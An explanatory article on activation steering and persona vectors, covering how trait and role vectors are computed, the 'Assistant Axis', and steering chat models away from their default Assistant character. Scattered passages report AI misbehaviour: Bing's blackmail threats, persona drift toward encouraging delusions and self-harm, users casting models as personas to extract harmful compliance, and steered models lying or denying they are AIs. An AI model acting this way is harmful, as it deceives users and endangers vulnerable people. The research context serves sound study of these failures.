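# Activation steering and persona vectors for eliciting non-assistant characters

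## The Assistant as a model's default character

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the request. While the model generates text, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity to make the output, for example, more formal or more flattering. A persona vector, or trait vector, is a steering vector for a character trait such as sarcasm. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude present users with one character by default, a helpful and even-tempered AI that researchers call the Assistant. Steering can keep a model in that character or push it towards a different one.

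### From predicting text to answering as the Assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, w₁ … wₙ, it computes the probability of each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task roughly as predicting which tokens are likely to follow if the text came from the same source as the public text of the internet. A model trained only on this task is called a base model.

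A base model continues text in whatever voice the text already has. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Lambert (2026) gives this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models. Fiction is harder to continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) show the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants.

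There is a compact way to write this down. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat human dialogue as a mixture over speakers, and a base model as an approximation to that mixture. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as mood, beliefs and aims. Then

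p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The formula describes picking a speaker, z, who fits the context, then picking something that speaker would write. If the context contains little information about the speaker, such as a few demographic facts, many values of z remain possible and the continuations vary. Two runs from the same facts can produce people who contradict each other. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, since the description fits both people.

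The simplest way to make a base model act as an assistant is to put example conversations in its prompt. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers in 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question and let the model write the next reply. Developers now go further and change the model itself through post-training, which produces a tuned model. Lambert describes the usual steps as fine-tuning on example conversations, then training on people's preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. These steps all rely on a fixed format that labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. The system message, or system prompt, holds standing instructions that the user does not normally see. In Lambert's example, it tells the model that it is a friendly chatbot who always answers in the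 style of a pirate.

Developers normally leave the user's words out of the objective for this training, so the model gets further practice in predicting only the assistant's lines. Kang and colleagues argue that, in the notation above, the personality part of z stops depending much on c, so the same speaker appears whatever the conversation. When asked for the capital of France, a tuned model answers that it is Paris.

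### Models as players of characters

The view that a language model plays characters is older than most chat products. The researcher janus described it in *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Until then, writers on AI safety had sorted imagined AI systems into types such as agents, which pursue their own goals, genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. janus argued that GPT models fit none of these types and are instead simulators. The characters in their text are simulacra, which come and go with the prompt. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student who fails an exam, but the failure reflects the student's knowledge. In the same way, a character's ignorance or malice belongs to the character rather than the model.

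Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea the following year, partly as a guard against treating chatbots as people. They compare the model to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part in advance. If a user gives up in a game of twenty questions and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so no single object was fixed from the start. They argue that character works the same way, with many possible roles open at first and the conversation narrowing them down. They conclude that a base model is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath.

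Both texts are mainly about base models, but Marks and colleagues argue that the same account largely holds after post-training. Under their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which is odd for an AI but natural for a character learned from human writing. They also report that many internal representations keep their meaning after post-training. They caution that the representations that survive from the base model may also be the easiest to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. They leave open whether the Assistant's traits account for all of a chat model's behaviour, or whether the underlying network has something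 like aims of its own.

Kang and colleagues are less inclined to describe tuned models this way. They hold that instruction training breaks the simple mixture because the model now treats each turn as containing something to obey. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kang and colleagues measured tuned models' replies to prompts, and a character could be missing from those replies while the material for it remains in the network. Activation steering is interesting largely because of that possibility. A vector might bring back another character if post-training only selected among the existing ones, but there would be little to bring back if post-training overwrote them.

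### Where in the model steering acts

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Google's small chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers usually add a steering vector here. Steering depends on the empirical finding that many concepts, including character traits, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters.

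Raw activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often break them down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many have a recognisable meaning. Marks and colleagues point to features for sarcasm and secrecy that are strongly active on text about people showing those traits. When researchers injected these features into a chat model's activations, the Assistant became sarcastic or secretive. The model used the same features for people in the training text and for the Assistant, as one would expect if the Assistant is one character among many.

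Researchers then have to decide whether each output is in character, and there are usually far too many outputs for people to read. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles. Researchers normally use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the outputs against a rubric. Judges make mistakes, so careful researchers compare their scores with human ratings. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, built a judge to score how much a message resembles one from a real user. It ranked a synthetic message above the real one in 12% of pairs, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80.

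### What counts as a non-assistant character

Researchers use the word "persona" for at least three different things, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

The smallest departure from the default character is the Assistant with one trait changed. Lambert reproduces answers from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B to the question "Where can I buy steroids?" The ordinary version's answer is "I can't help with that." The answer from a version fine-tuned to be sarcastic is also a refusal, but it first suggests that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. The character is still an AI assistant refusing a request, but in a different manner. A trait vector is meant to produce the same sort of change as the fine-tuning did here.

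Assigning a role goes further by giving the speaker a new identity. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) told Gemma that it was Jamy, a janitor at a CD store, and had it answer everyday remarks and requests as Jamy. Their other roles were an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. Whichever character is assigned, it still takes the assistant's turns in the conversation and answers the user.

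Other speakers are not AIs and do not take the assistant's role, such as David in the story about the job reference, or an ordinary user. Jeong and colleagues had a model write a user's opening request for help with flat-pack furniture. When they steered it towards the user's side of the conversation, it wrote a plain greeting and a request for guidance. Without steering, it wrote something closer to a project brief, asking for a review of the manual, an inventory of parts and tools, and step-by-step instructions.

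The boundary between a role and a speaker who is not an AI can blur. If a researcher instructs a tuned model to act as a user, the user becomes an assigned role, and most work on simulated users is done this way. The distinction still seems to reflect a difference inside the network. Danilov and colleagues found that roles keep a core of features associated with the Assistant that characters in generated stories lack.

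### Three senses of range

People who complain that chat models have a narrow range may mean any of three things, and experiments measure them separately.

Reach is the number of different characters a model can produce. To study it, researchers need to list roles or traits and count how many appear when they ask the model for them or steer it towards them.

Depth is how fully the model takes on a character once it appears. Lu and colleagues gave their judge three labels for this. A response is "fully role-playing" if it takes on the role without mentioning that the speaker is an AI, "somewhat role-playing" if the speaker still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role, and "no role-playing" if the model refuses or never really takes on the role. Tuned models' responses are often "somewhat role-playing". For example, a model told to be a lawyer may introduce itself as a language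 model that can provide legal advice, without adopting a lawyer's name or past.

Variety is how much the output differs from one attempt to the next while the character stays the same. A pirate who greets every visitor with the same sentence may have depth but no variety. Kang and colleagues came close to measuring variety when they sampled eight continuations of the same conversation from base and tuned versions of seven open models. On Reddit conversations, the base version's continuations overlapped less with one another, in both wording and meaning, for all seven models. This is solid evidence of lost diversity, but it doesn't separate variety within one character from differences between characters. A Reddit thread seldom determines who speaks next, so a base model's eight continuations may come from eight different implied people. To measure variety within one character, an experimenter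 would first have to fix the speaker, which Kang and colleagues suggest doing with a long first-person backstory.

### Reasons to leave the Assistant, and to keep it

Fiction is the obvious reason to want characters other than the Assistant. A novel needs liars, bores and villains. Shanahan and colleagues observed early on that the training that makes a chatbot safer can also make it less creative.

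Simulated users are a more recent reason. Companies and researchers test AI systems by having a second model play the customer, since real customers are slow and expensive, but tuned models play this role badly. Kang and colleagues compared people and models in a travel-planning exercise in which the user has a private list of ten preferences, one of them for outdoor seating because of COVID. When the system opened by asking how the user was doing, the human and a base model both said they were fine. The tuned model said it was good, then asked for recommendations that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned simulators averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 stated preferences per message, against 0.9 for people. Part of that gap arises because tuned models repeat the wording of their brief, which makes their preferences easier to spot and count.

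Jeong and colleagues call the underlying tendency assistant bias. A simulated user with this bias cooperates until the task is done, even when a real user would get confused, lose trust and leave. The test then records successes that the system would not have had with real users, so its developers overestimate how well the system works.

Knowing which characters a network can represent also matters for safety. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, made a model broadly malicious. In GPT-4o, one feature controlled this change most strongly, and the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This suggests that the training strengthened a character the model could already represent.

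Developers have good reasons to want a model to remain in its Assistant character. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. Lu and colleagues found slower versions of the same problem, which they call persona drift, in long simulated conversations with open models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes two cases in a plain-language account. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B moved from cautious hedging to encouraging a user's delusion that they were awakening the AI's consciousness. Llama 3.3 70B gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion and then responded enthusiastically to hints of self-harm.

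Some users cause the shift on purpose, by casting the model as a character who would comply with a harmful request. Anthropic reports that personas close to the Assistant rarely complied with such requests, while some distant ones complied at substantial rates. It attributes this to the model losing the safeguards that post-training attached to the Assistant when it moves away from that character. If so, the same loss would occur when a novelist or tester steers a model away for harmless reasons.

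## How a vector for a trait or role is computed and applied

To compute a trait vector, a researcher has a model answer the same questions in and out of character, then measures how its activations differ. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this procedure in *Persona Vectors* in July 2025, so a person only has to write a short description of the trait. Other groups have since adopted the automated procedure with small changes.

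### Collecting responses with and without the trait

The description of a trait can be a single line, such as Lambert's example of sycophancy as excessive agreeableness and flattery. The researcher gives it to a strong language model, which writes the materials for the experiment. For each trait in *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric.

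In each pair of prompts, one tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to show the opposite. In an example pair from Lu and colleagues, one prompt tells the model to be "impolite or harsh" and the other tells it to stay polite even when giving its true opinion. The questions must let the trait show without naming it. "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" works well because an acerbic speaker and a diplomatic one would answer it differently.

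The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Feng and colleagues used twenty of their forty questions for this and kept the other twenty to test the finished vector. Pairing the first twenty with the five prompts of each kind gave 100 combinations per kind.

Models do not always follow the system prompt, so an LLM judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, or marks it as a refusal. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs had a gap of 50 points or more. If many polite answers stayed in the impolite set, the vector would mostly reflect the difference in instructions rather than in behavior.

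The procedure therefore needs a model that can already show the trait when asked. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to compute an "evil" vector for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write any examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so they had no evil responses to average.

### From responses to a vector

Let x be a response of T tokens, and let hₜ(x) be the residual stream at token t, read at one chosen layer. The researcher first averages over the tokens of the response:

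a(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(x)

The trait vector v is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

v = (1/n⁺) Σ a(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ a(x⁻)

Here x⁺ runs over the n⁺ responses that show the trait, and x⁻ over the n⁻ responses that do not. The vectors are all lists of the same length, 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

Because both sets answer the same questions, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, such as the topic and the language. It keeps all the differences, including any the researcher didn't want. If the sarcastic answers also happen to be shorter, v will contain some brevity. Using several prompts and many questions reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, but not of differences that always accompany the trait.

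The same responses give a different vector at each layer, so researchers compute several and test which one steers best. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the same strength. With the vector for carelessness, the judge's score was 3.6 at layer 5, 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. Layer 20 was also the best on average over their ten traits. This may be because early layers do not yet represent anything as abstract as carelessness, while a change in a late layer has few layers left to process it.

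To steer, the researcher changes the residual stream at the chosen layer each time the model processes a token:

h ← h + αv

The arrow means that the sum replaces the old value of h. The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 has no effect. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the researcher can switch the character off between replies. With Feng and colleagues' vector for nervousness, the judge's score on the held-out questions was 6.6 at α = −1, 13.0 without steering, 45.6 at α = 1 and 96.8 at α = 2.

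### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a model's residual stream had only three numbers per token, and a researcher wanted a vector for sarcasm. The values in this example are invented.

The first sarcastic response has two tokens, with activations (2, 0, 3) and (4, 2, 1), so its average is (3, 1, 2). A second sarcastic response averages (5, 1, 0). The mean of the sarcastic set is (4, 1, 1). Two sincere responses average (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 3), which gives a mean of (1, 1, 2). The trait vector is

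v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 2) = (3, 0, −1)

The second number is zero because both sets have the same average there. The researcher now steers the model while it answers two new questions, one about the weather and one about tax.

| | Activation before steering | At α = 0.5 | At α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather question | (2, 5, 1) | (3.5, 5, 0.5) | (8, 5, −1) |
| Tax question | (0, −1, 4) | (1.5, −1, 3.5) | (6, −1, 2) |
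| Shift added to both | | (1.5, 0, −0.5) | (6, 0, −2) |

A fixed vector adds the same shift to the model's activations whatever the user asks. With a system prompt such as "be sarcastic", the model can follow the instruction to a different degree depending on the request. Under steering, any such adjustment has to come from the layers after the steered one. Those layers are nonlinear, so the same shift can still change one answer much more than another.

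In the example, adding v once (α = 1) moves the sincere average, (1, 1, 2), to the sarcastic average, (4, 1, 1). Setting α = 2 moves it well past the sarcastic average, to activations the model may never have produced while writing the examples.

### A short history of steering

The idea of doing arithmetic on the vectors inside a language model predates chatbots. Lambert traces it to word2vec, a program that represents words as vectors, in which king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen.

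In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied similar arithmetic to a model as it writes. Their method, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts. In one example, they subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added a multiple of the result while the model processed a new prompt. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

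Turner and colleagues also gave a reason why steering might produce text that prompting cannot. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be capable of both eloquence and mathematics. But if it imitates accurately, it would give eloquent mathematical prose a very low probability, because nobody in its training data wrote any. There may be no prompt that produces such prose, whereas a vector could activate both abilities at once. The argument is attractive for anyone who wants new characters, but their experiments on topics, sentiment and toxicity did not test it.

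A vector from one pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs (published as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024, under another surname of the same first author). Each pair was one multiple-choice question, answered "A" on one side and "B" on the other, where one letter matched the behaviour and the other its opposite. They read the activations at that letter. The two sides are nearly identical, so little besides the behaviour should differ.

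The vectors worked better on some behaviours than others. Adding the vector for corrigibility, which here means willingness to let people change the model, raised the average probability of the matching answer in Llama 2 13B Chat from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting it lowered that probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector only slightly lowered the same measure, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it did change free-form answers. In one example, the smaller 7B model agreed that people should eat only dessert.

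Hobbyists soon began using the technique. In January 2024, the blogger Theia Vogel (vgel) published *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* and released a small software library for making "control vectors", following work on representation engineering from the Center for AI Safety. Each vector took about a minute to make. vgel built one from prompts that asked Mistral-7B to pretend to be honest or untruthful, then asked the model what to tell a boss after arriving late from a party. At a strength of −2, the model's answer was that the sky was green and that it had gone out on the moon. At −1.5, the answer was a believable lie that the party was a work event.

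The best-known public demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic let people talk to Golden Gate Claude. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) describes it as a model steered towards acting as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had found an SAE feature for the bridge and kept it highly active, using that feature as the direction rather than a difference between two sets of prompts.

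Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are computed from whole responses that the model has written in character, rather than from the single answer letter used in contrastive activation addition. A language model also does most of the preparation. Whole responses contain more of a character, such as its tone and choice of detail, but they differ in more ways unrelated to the character.

### Choices that change the result

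Researchers may compute a "pirate vector" in quite different ways, and the biggest difference is usually the reference they subtract. Traits have natural opposites, so a sarcasm vector compares sarcastic responses with sincere ones, but a role such as pirate has no opposite. Lu and colleagues computed role vectors by writing five system prompts per role and no negative prompts, asking 240 questions under each prompt, and averaging the activations of the responses that played the role. They averaged full and partial role-playing responses separately, so one role could produce two vectors.

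A role vector of this kind is a location in the model's activation space, and it still contains everything the role shares with other responses. In the three-number example, it would correspond to the sarcastic average (4, 1, 1), including the middle 1 that sincere responses also have. To get a useful direction, researchers subtract a reference vector from it. Subtracting the average of all roles from the pirate vector should leave mostly what is specific to pirates. Subtracting the default Assistant vector instead should also leave whatever separates human characters from an AI. Jeong and colleagues use a different comparison for their user-role vector, contrasting the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue.

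The simplest way to turn two sets of activations into a direction is to subtract the mean of one from the mean of the other. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two sets apart, and steer at right angles to its boundary. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared four kinds of probe vector and two kinds of mean difference on 14 models, and found that the mean differences performed best.

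A probe can classify activations accurately and still be of little use for steering. To collect activations for their probes, Blas and colleagues asked each model whether a statement such as "I like to see the best in others" described it, and filled in "Yes" or "No" as its answer. Probes trained on these activations separated the two sets perfectly in every case. When the model instead made the statement as part of a description of itself, probes were perfect in only 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues attribute the gap to the meaning of "Yes" and "No". A probe can classify these answers very well by detecting agreement with the statement rather than the trait itself.

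vgel used a third method, principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of data varies most, here the differences between paired activations. This works if the trait is the main thing that varies. If something else varies more, the first component will follow that instead. Lu and colleagues recommend a difference of means for separating the Assistant from other characters, because the first component is not certain to capture that contrast in every model.

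The wording of the prompts matters with any of these methods. When vgel made a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs, the opposite prompt said "sober from psychedelic drugs", because plain "sober" would have brought alcohol into the vector. The choice of language model to write the prompts also makes some difference. Feng and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B on a personality test with a maximum of 10. It scored 9.60 when steered with vectors from prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vectors from prompts by a Qwen model with about a billion parameters were still usable, with a score of 8.93.

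Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs to every token after the prompt. Blas and colleagues also steer only the tokens the model writes, to avoid altering its instructions. Lu and colleagues steer every token, including the question, which could change how the model processes a request as well as how it answers. This may help elicit a character, since a paranoid person also hears questions differently, but it makes it harder to tell where an effect came from.

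Most persona work steers the residual stream at one layer, but vgel's example script steers it at thirteen. Some researchers target individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

Strength is the hardest setting to compare between papers because they use different units. A strength of 2 may be mild in one paper and extreme in another, even for the same trait in the same model. Zeng and colleagues use raw units, with α from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, so the size of the shift depends on the length of v. In the example above, v has a length of about 3.2, and at α = 2 the shift is longer than either of the activations it is added to. Lu and colleagues scale the shift to the average length of the residual stream at that layer, which they measure on ordinary chats. If that average were 5 in the example, a strength of 0.5 would mean a shift of length 2.5, or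 α ≈ 0.8 in raw units. Blas and colleagues calibrate strength by the distance between the averages of the two sets.

### Why a working vector need not be the model's own representation

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors can have the same effect, so a model that becomes sarcastic when a vector is added doesn't necessarily represent sarcasm along that vector's direction.

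Their argument concerns the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Write o(h) for the logits that result from an activation h. For a small push, the change is roughly proportional to the push:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The matrix J contains how much each logit changes when each number in h changes. Suppose some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, so that adding it has no effect on the logits. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. The same holds for v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

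In the example with three numbers, if the later layers ignored the second number, (3, 10, −1) would steer the model in the same way as (3, 0, −1). Yet the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only 0.30, so someone who compared them by this measure would think they had little to do with each other.

The algebra is sound, but it assumes that some directions have no effect on the output. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, often far more rows than columns, so such directions may not exist. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured activations from 200 prompts rather than J itself, and found that the activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. This is weak evidence,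 because a direction along which activations seldom vary can still affect the output, and 200 prompts can reveal only about 200 directions if each supplies one activation. They acknowledge that the link between low variation and lack of effect is unproven.

To test the conclusion more directly, they computed a mean-difference vector from 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, and added a random vector perpendicular to it. They then measured the trait in the outputs with automatic classifiers. The average difference between outputs with and without the random addition was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. On some other sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attributed this to noisy classifiers.

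The mean-difference vector and the first principal component of the same activations had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, but the traits in the resulting outputs never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the outputs scored about the same. These matches are convincing evidence of similar steering effects only if both vectors changed the output substantially, because two vectors that did nothing would also produce matching scores. The figures for this comparison do not include how far the steered outputs were from unsteered text.

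A further test, on the logits, suggests that "the same effect" is too strong. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the original, Qwen's logits changed by about as much as the original vector had changed them. They point out that this was 0.67 to 0.73 times the change from replacing the original with a random vector. But replacing the original also removes its effect. If the added vector had an unrelated effect of the same size, the expected ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within the range they found. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, and support their view better.

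On this evidence, the vectors are interchangeable only when measured by trait score. A judge that scores only sarcasm will give similar marks to many vectors, some of which may also change the length of the replies, their accuracy or how readily the model refuses. Even so, the evidence undermines the inference that if a vector steers a model toward a trait, it is how the model represents that trait.

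It also makes comparisons between vectors harder to interpret. A low cosine similarity between two sarcasm vectors does not show that the model has two kinds of sarcasm. To argue that a direction is the one the model itself uses, a researcher needs more evidence than the effect of adding it, such as the direction becoming active without being added when the model reads about sarcastic people. Marks and colleagues have such evidence for some SAE features.

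## The direction that separates the Assistant from other characters

Steering a model away from the Assistant requires knowing which direction separates the Assistant from other characters. To look for this direction, Lu and colleagues had three open models play hundreds of characters in a January 2026 study. They recorded the activations and compared them with those of the same models answering as themselves.

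### A map of hundreds of characters

The 275 roles ranged from the ordinary, such as editor and gamer, to the strange, such as oracle, leviathan and egregore (a kind of group mind). Lu and colleagues drew up the list with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote the system prompts. Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions in every role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers as itself, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

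The researchers computed the role vectors at the model's middle layer, with separate vectors for full and partial role-play. They kept a vector only if it was based on at least ten responses. This left 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

Each vector contains thousands of numbers, so nobody can see by inspection how the characters differ. Principal component analysis reduces such a set to a few directions. It first subtracts the average of all the role vectors, r̄, from each vector rᵢ, which removes what the roles have in common. It then finds the direction u, of length 1, along which the remaining differences are largest, by maximising

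Σᵢ ((rᵢ − r̄) · u)²

The product inside the square is the position of role i along u. The direction that gives the largest sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first 4 components accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. If the roles differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, each component would account for very little of the variation. Lu and colleagues call the space of these components persona space.

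A person has to infer what a component means from the roles at either end. The first component ran from characters such as the bard, the trickster and the ghost at one end to the evaluator, the reviewer, the analyst and the consultant at the other. Activations from different models can't be compared number by number, so Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with the component in each model, then correlated these measurements between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

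The models agreed less on the later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings, such as the hive and the swarm, to individuals, such as the teenager and the procrastinator, and the two models' components correlated at 0.89. Gemma's second component correlated with the others at less than 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56.

When Lu and colleagues located the default Assistant on this map, it was extreme on the first component and fairly average on the other nine of the top ten. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles along a component, the Assistant was 0.03 from the edge on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge on the others. The generalist was among the roles most similar to it in all three models. The least similar roles included the fool, the zealot and the narcissist in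 Gemma and Llama, and the poet, the leviathan and the pirate in Qwen.

This result is partly due to how Lu and colleagues built the set. Qwen's 463 vectors come from 275 roles, so at least 188 must come from partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI. The same arithmetic gives at least 173 for Gemma and 102 for Llama. Because so many of the "characters" were the Assistant imitating a role, some component was likely to separate them from full role-play, with the Assistant near one end.

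Lu and colleagues also repeated the procedure with vectors for 240 traits in place of the roles. The first component again ran from traits one would expect of the Assistant, such as calmness and conscientiousness, to ones developers would discourage, such as flippancy and bitterness. The correlation between models was above 0.81. The pattern is therefore not just a product of counting half-played roles.

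### The Assistant Axis

For steering, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction than the first component. Let a be the model's mean activation when it answers as itself, and let r₁ … r_N be the role vectors from full role-play only. The Assistant Axis is

v = a − m, where m = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

Adding a multiple of v moves the model towards the Assistant, and subtracting one moves it away. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between v and the first principal component was above 0.71 in all three models, so the two directions are close but distinct.

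In Llama 3.1 70B, an older relative of one of the three models, the first component did not capture this contrast, and the default Assistant did not fall at one end of the component. The finding that characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant therefore held in three of the four models. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, Lu and colleagues no longer describe the axis as the leading component of persona space.

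A difference of means exists for any two sets of responses that differ at all, so finding an Assistant Axis in a model is not surprising. The effects of steering along it are more interesting.

### Steering away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles from near the Assistant's end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Without steering, the models usually accepted such a role while still identifying as an AI, which left plenty of room for steering to change the answer. Each role had four system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered five questions: who it was, its name, where it came from, whether it was a large language model, and whether it was role-playing. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the resulting 1,000 responses per model at each steering strength, mainly into four groups.

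| Speaker | What puts a response in this group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It identifies as an AI, including an AI that is playing the role | "My name is Qwen" |
| Human | It gives a human name or describes lived experience | A developer called Alex Carter |
| Nonhuman | It gives a software-like name without identifying as an AI assistant | AccountBot |
| Mystical | It speaks in an esoteric or theatrical way | "I am the gavel" |

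Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to answer as another character, but the kind of character differed by model. Llama took on a new identity most often, and about half of its identities were human. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and tended to use software-like names. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, with a birthplace and years of experience.

Two of Qwen's answers show the change. When told it was an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model said Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. With steering, it said it was "born in the vibrant city of São Paulo". When told it was a debugger and asked its name, it called itself Qwen without steering. With steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Neither system prompt mentioned Brazil or Alex Carter.

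Llama took on characters with less steering. Even with none, it answered as a planner called Ethan Thompson. It usually disclosed that it was role-playing when asked directly, but steering made this less likely too. In the engineer role, the unsteered model described itself as both a large language model and an engineer, while the steered model denied being a language model.

Stronger steering made the characters less like people with jobs. Qwen's debugger was called C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". Gemma, as a judge, said it came from the fires of the Legal Forge. Llama's planner gazed into the whispers of the cosmos before giving its name as Ka'zion. Lu and colleagues describe this voice as mystical and theatrical. It appeared in all three models, though more readily in Llama and Gemma.

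The voice is also repetitive. Lu and colleagues give ten examples of steered responses from Llama and Gemma in an appendix, and seven mention a tapestry. The speakers include a researcher, a moderator and a statistician, who would normally share little vocabulary. These are selected examples rather than a random sample, but they suggest that strong steering made many different professionals sound much the same.

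Anthropic suggests that the voice may be what "average role-playing" looks like at its extreme. A later study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that the ghosts and oracles on the list made the average role mystical. Yoo, Rozen and Harris drew 30 roles at random from the same list. Only the alien, the angel and the genie were not human, and most of the rest were people such as a doctor, a parent and a soldier. The axis from this sample had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the average role seems closer to an ordinary person than to a ghost.

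Another possible explanation is that strong steering pushes the activations past the average role, towards the end of persona space where the bards and ghosts are. But one of Lu and colleagues' results fits this explanation poorly. When they steered Qwen along the first component, which leads straight to the bards, it invented human experiences more often, relative to the mystical voice, than when they steered it along the Assistant Axis. Nobody yet has a good explanation for the mystical voice.

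### Leaving the Assistant does not choose a character

The formula for the axis explains why steering along it can't select a particular character. The vector r for any role can be written as

r = a + (m − a) + (r − m)

The sum starts at the Assistant, a. The term m − a, which equals −v, leads from the Assistant to the average role and is the same for every role. The term r − m leads from the average role to this particular one. Steering away from the Assistant supplies only the shared term, m − a.

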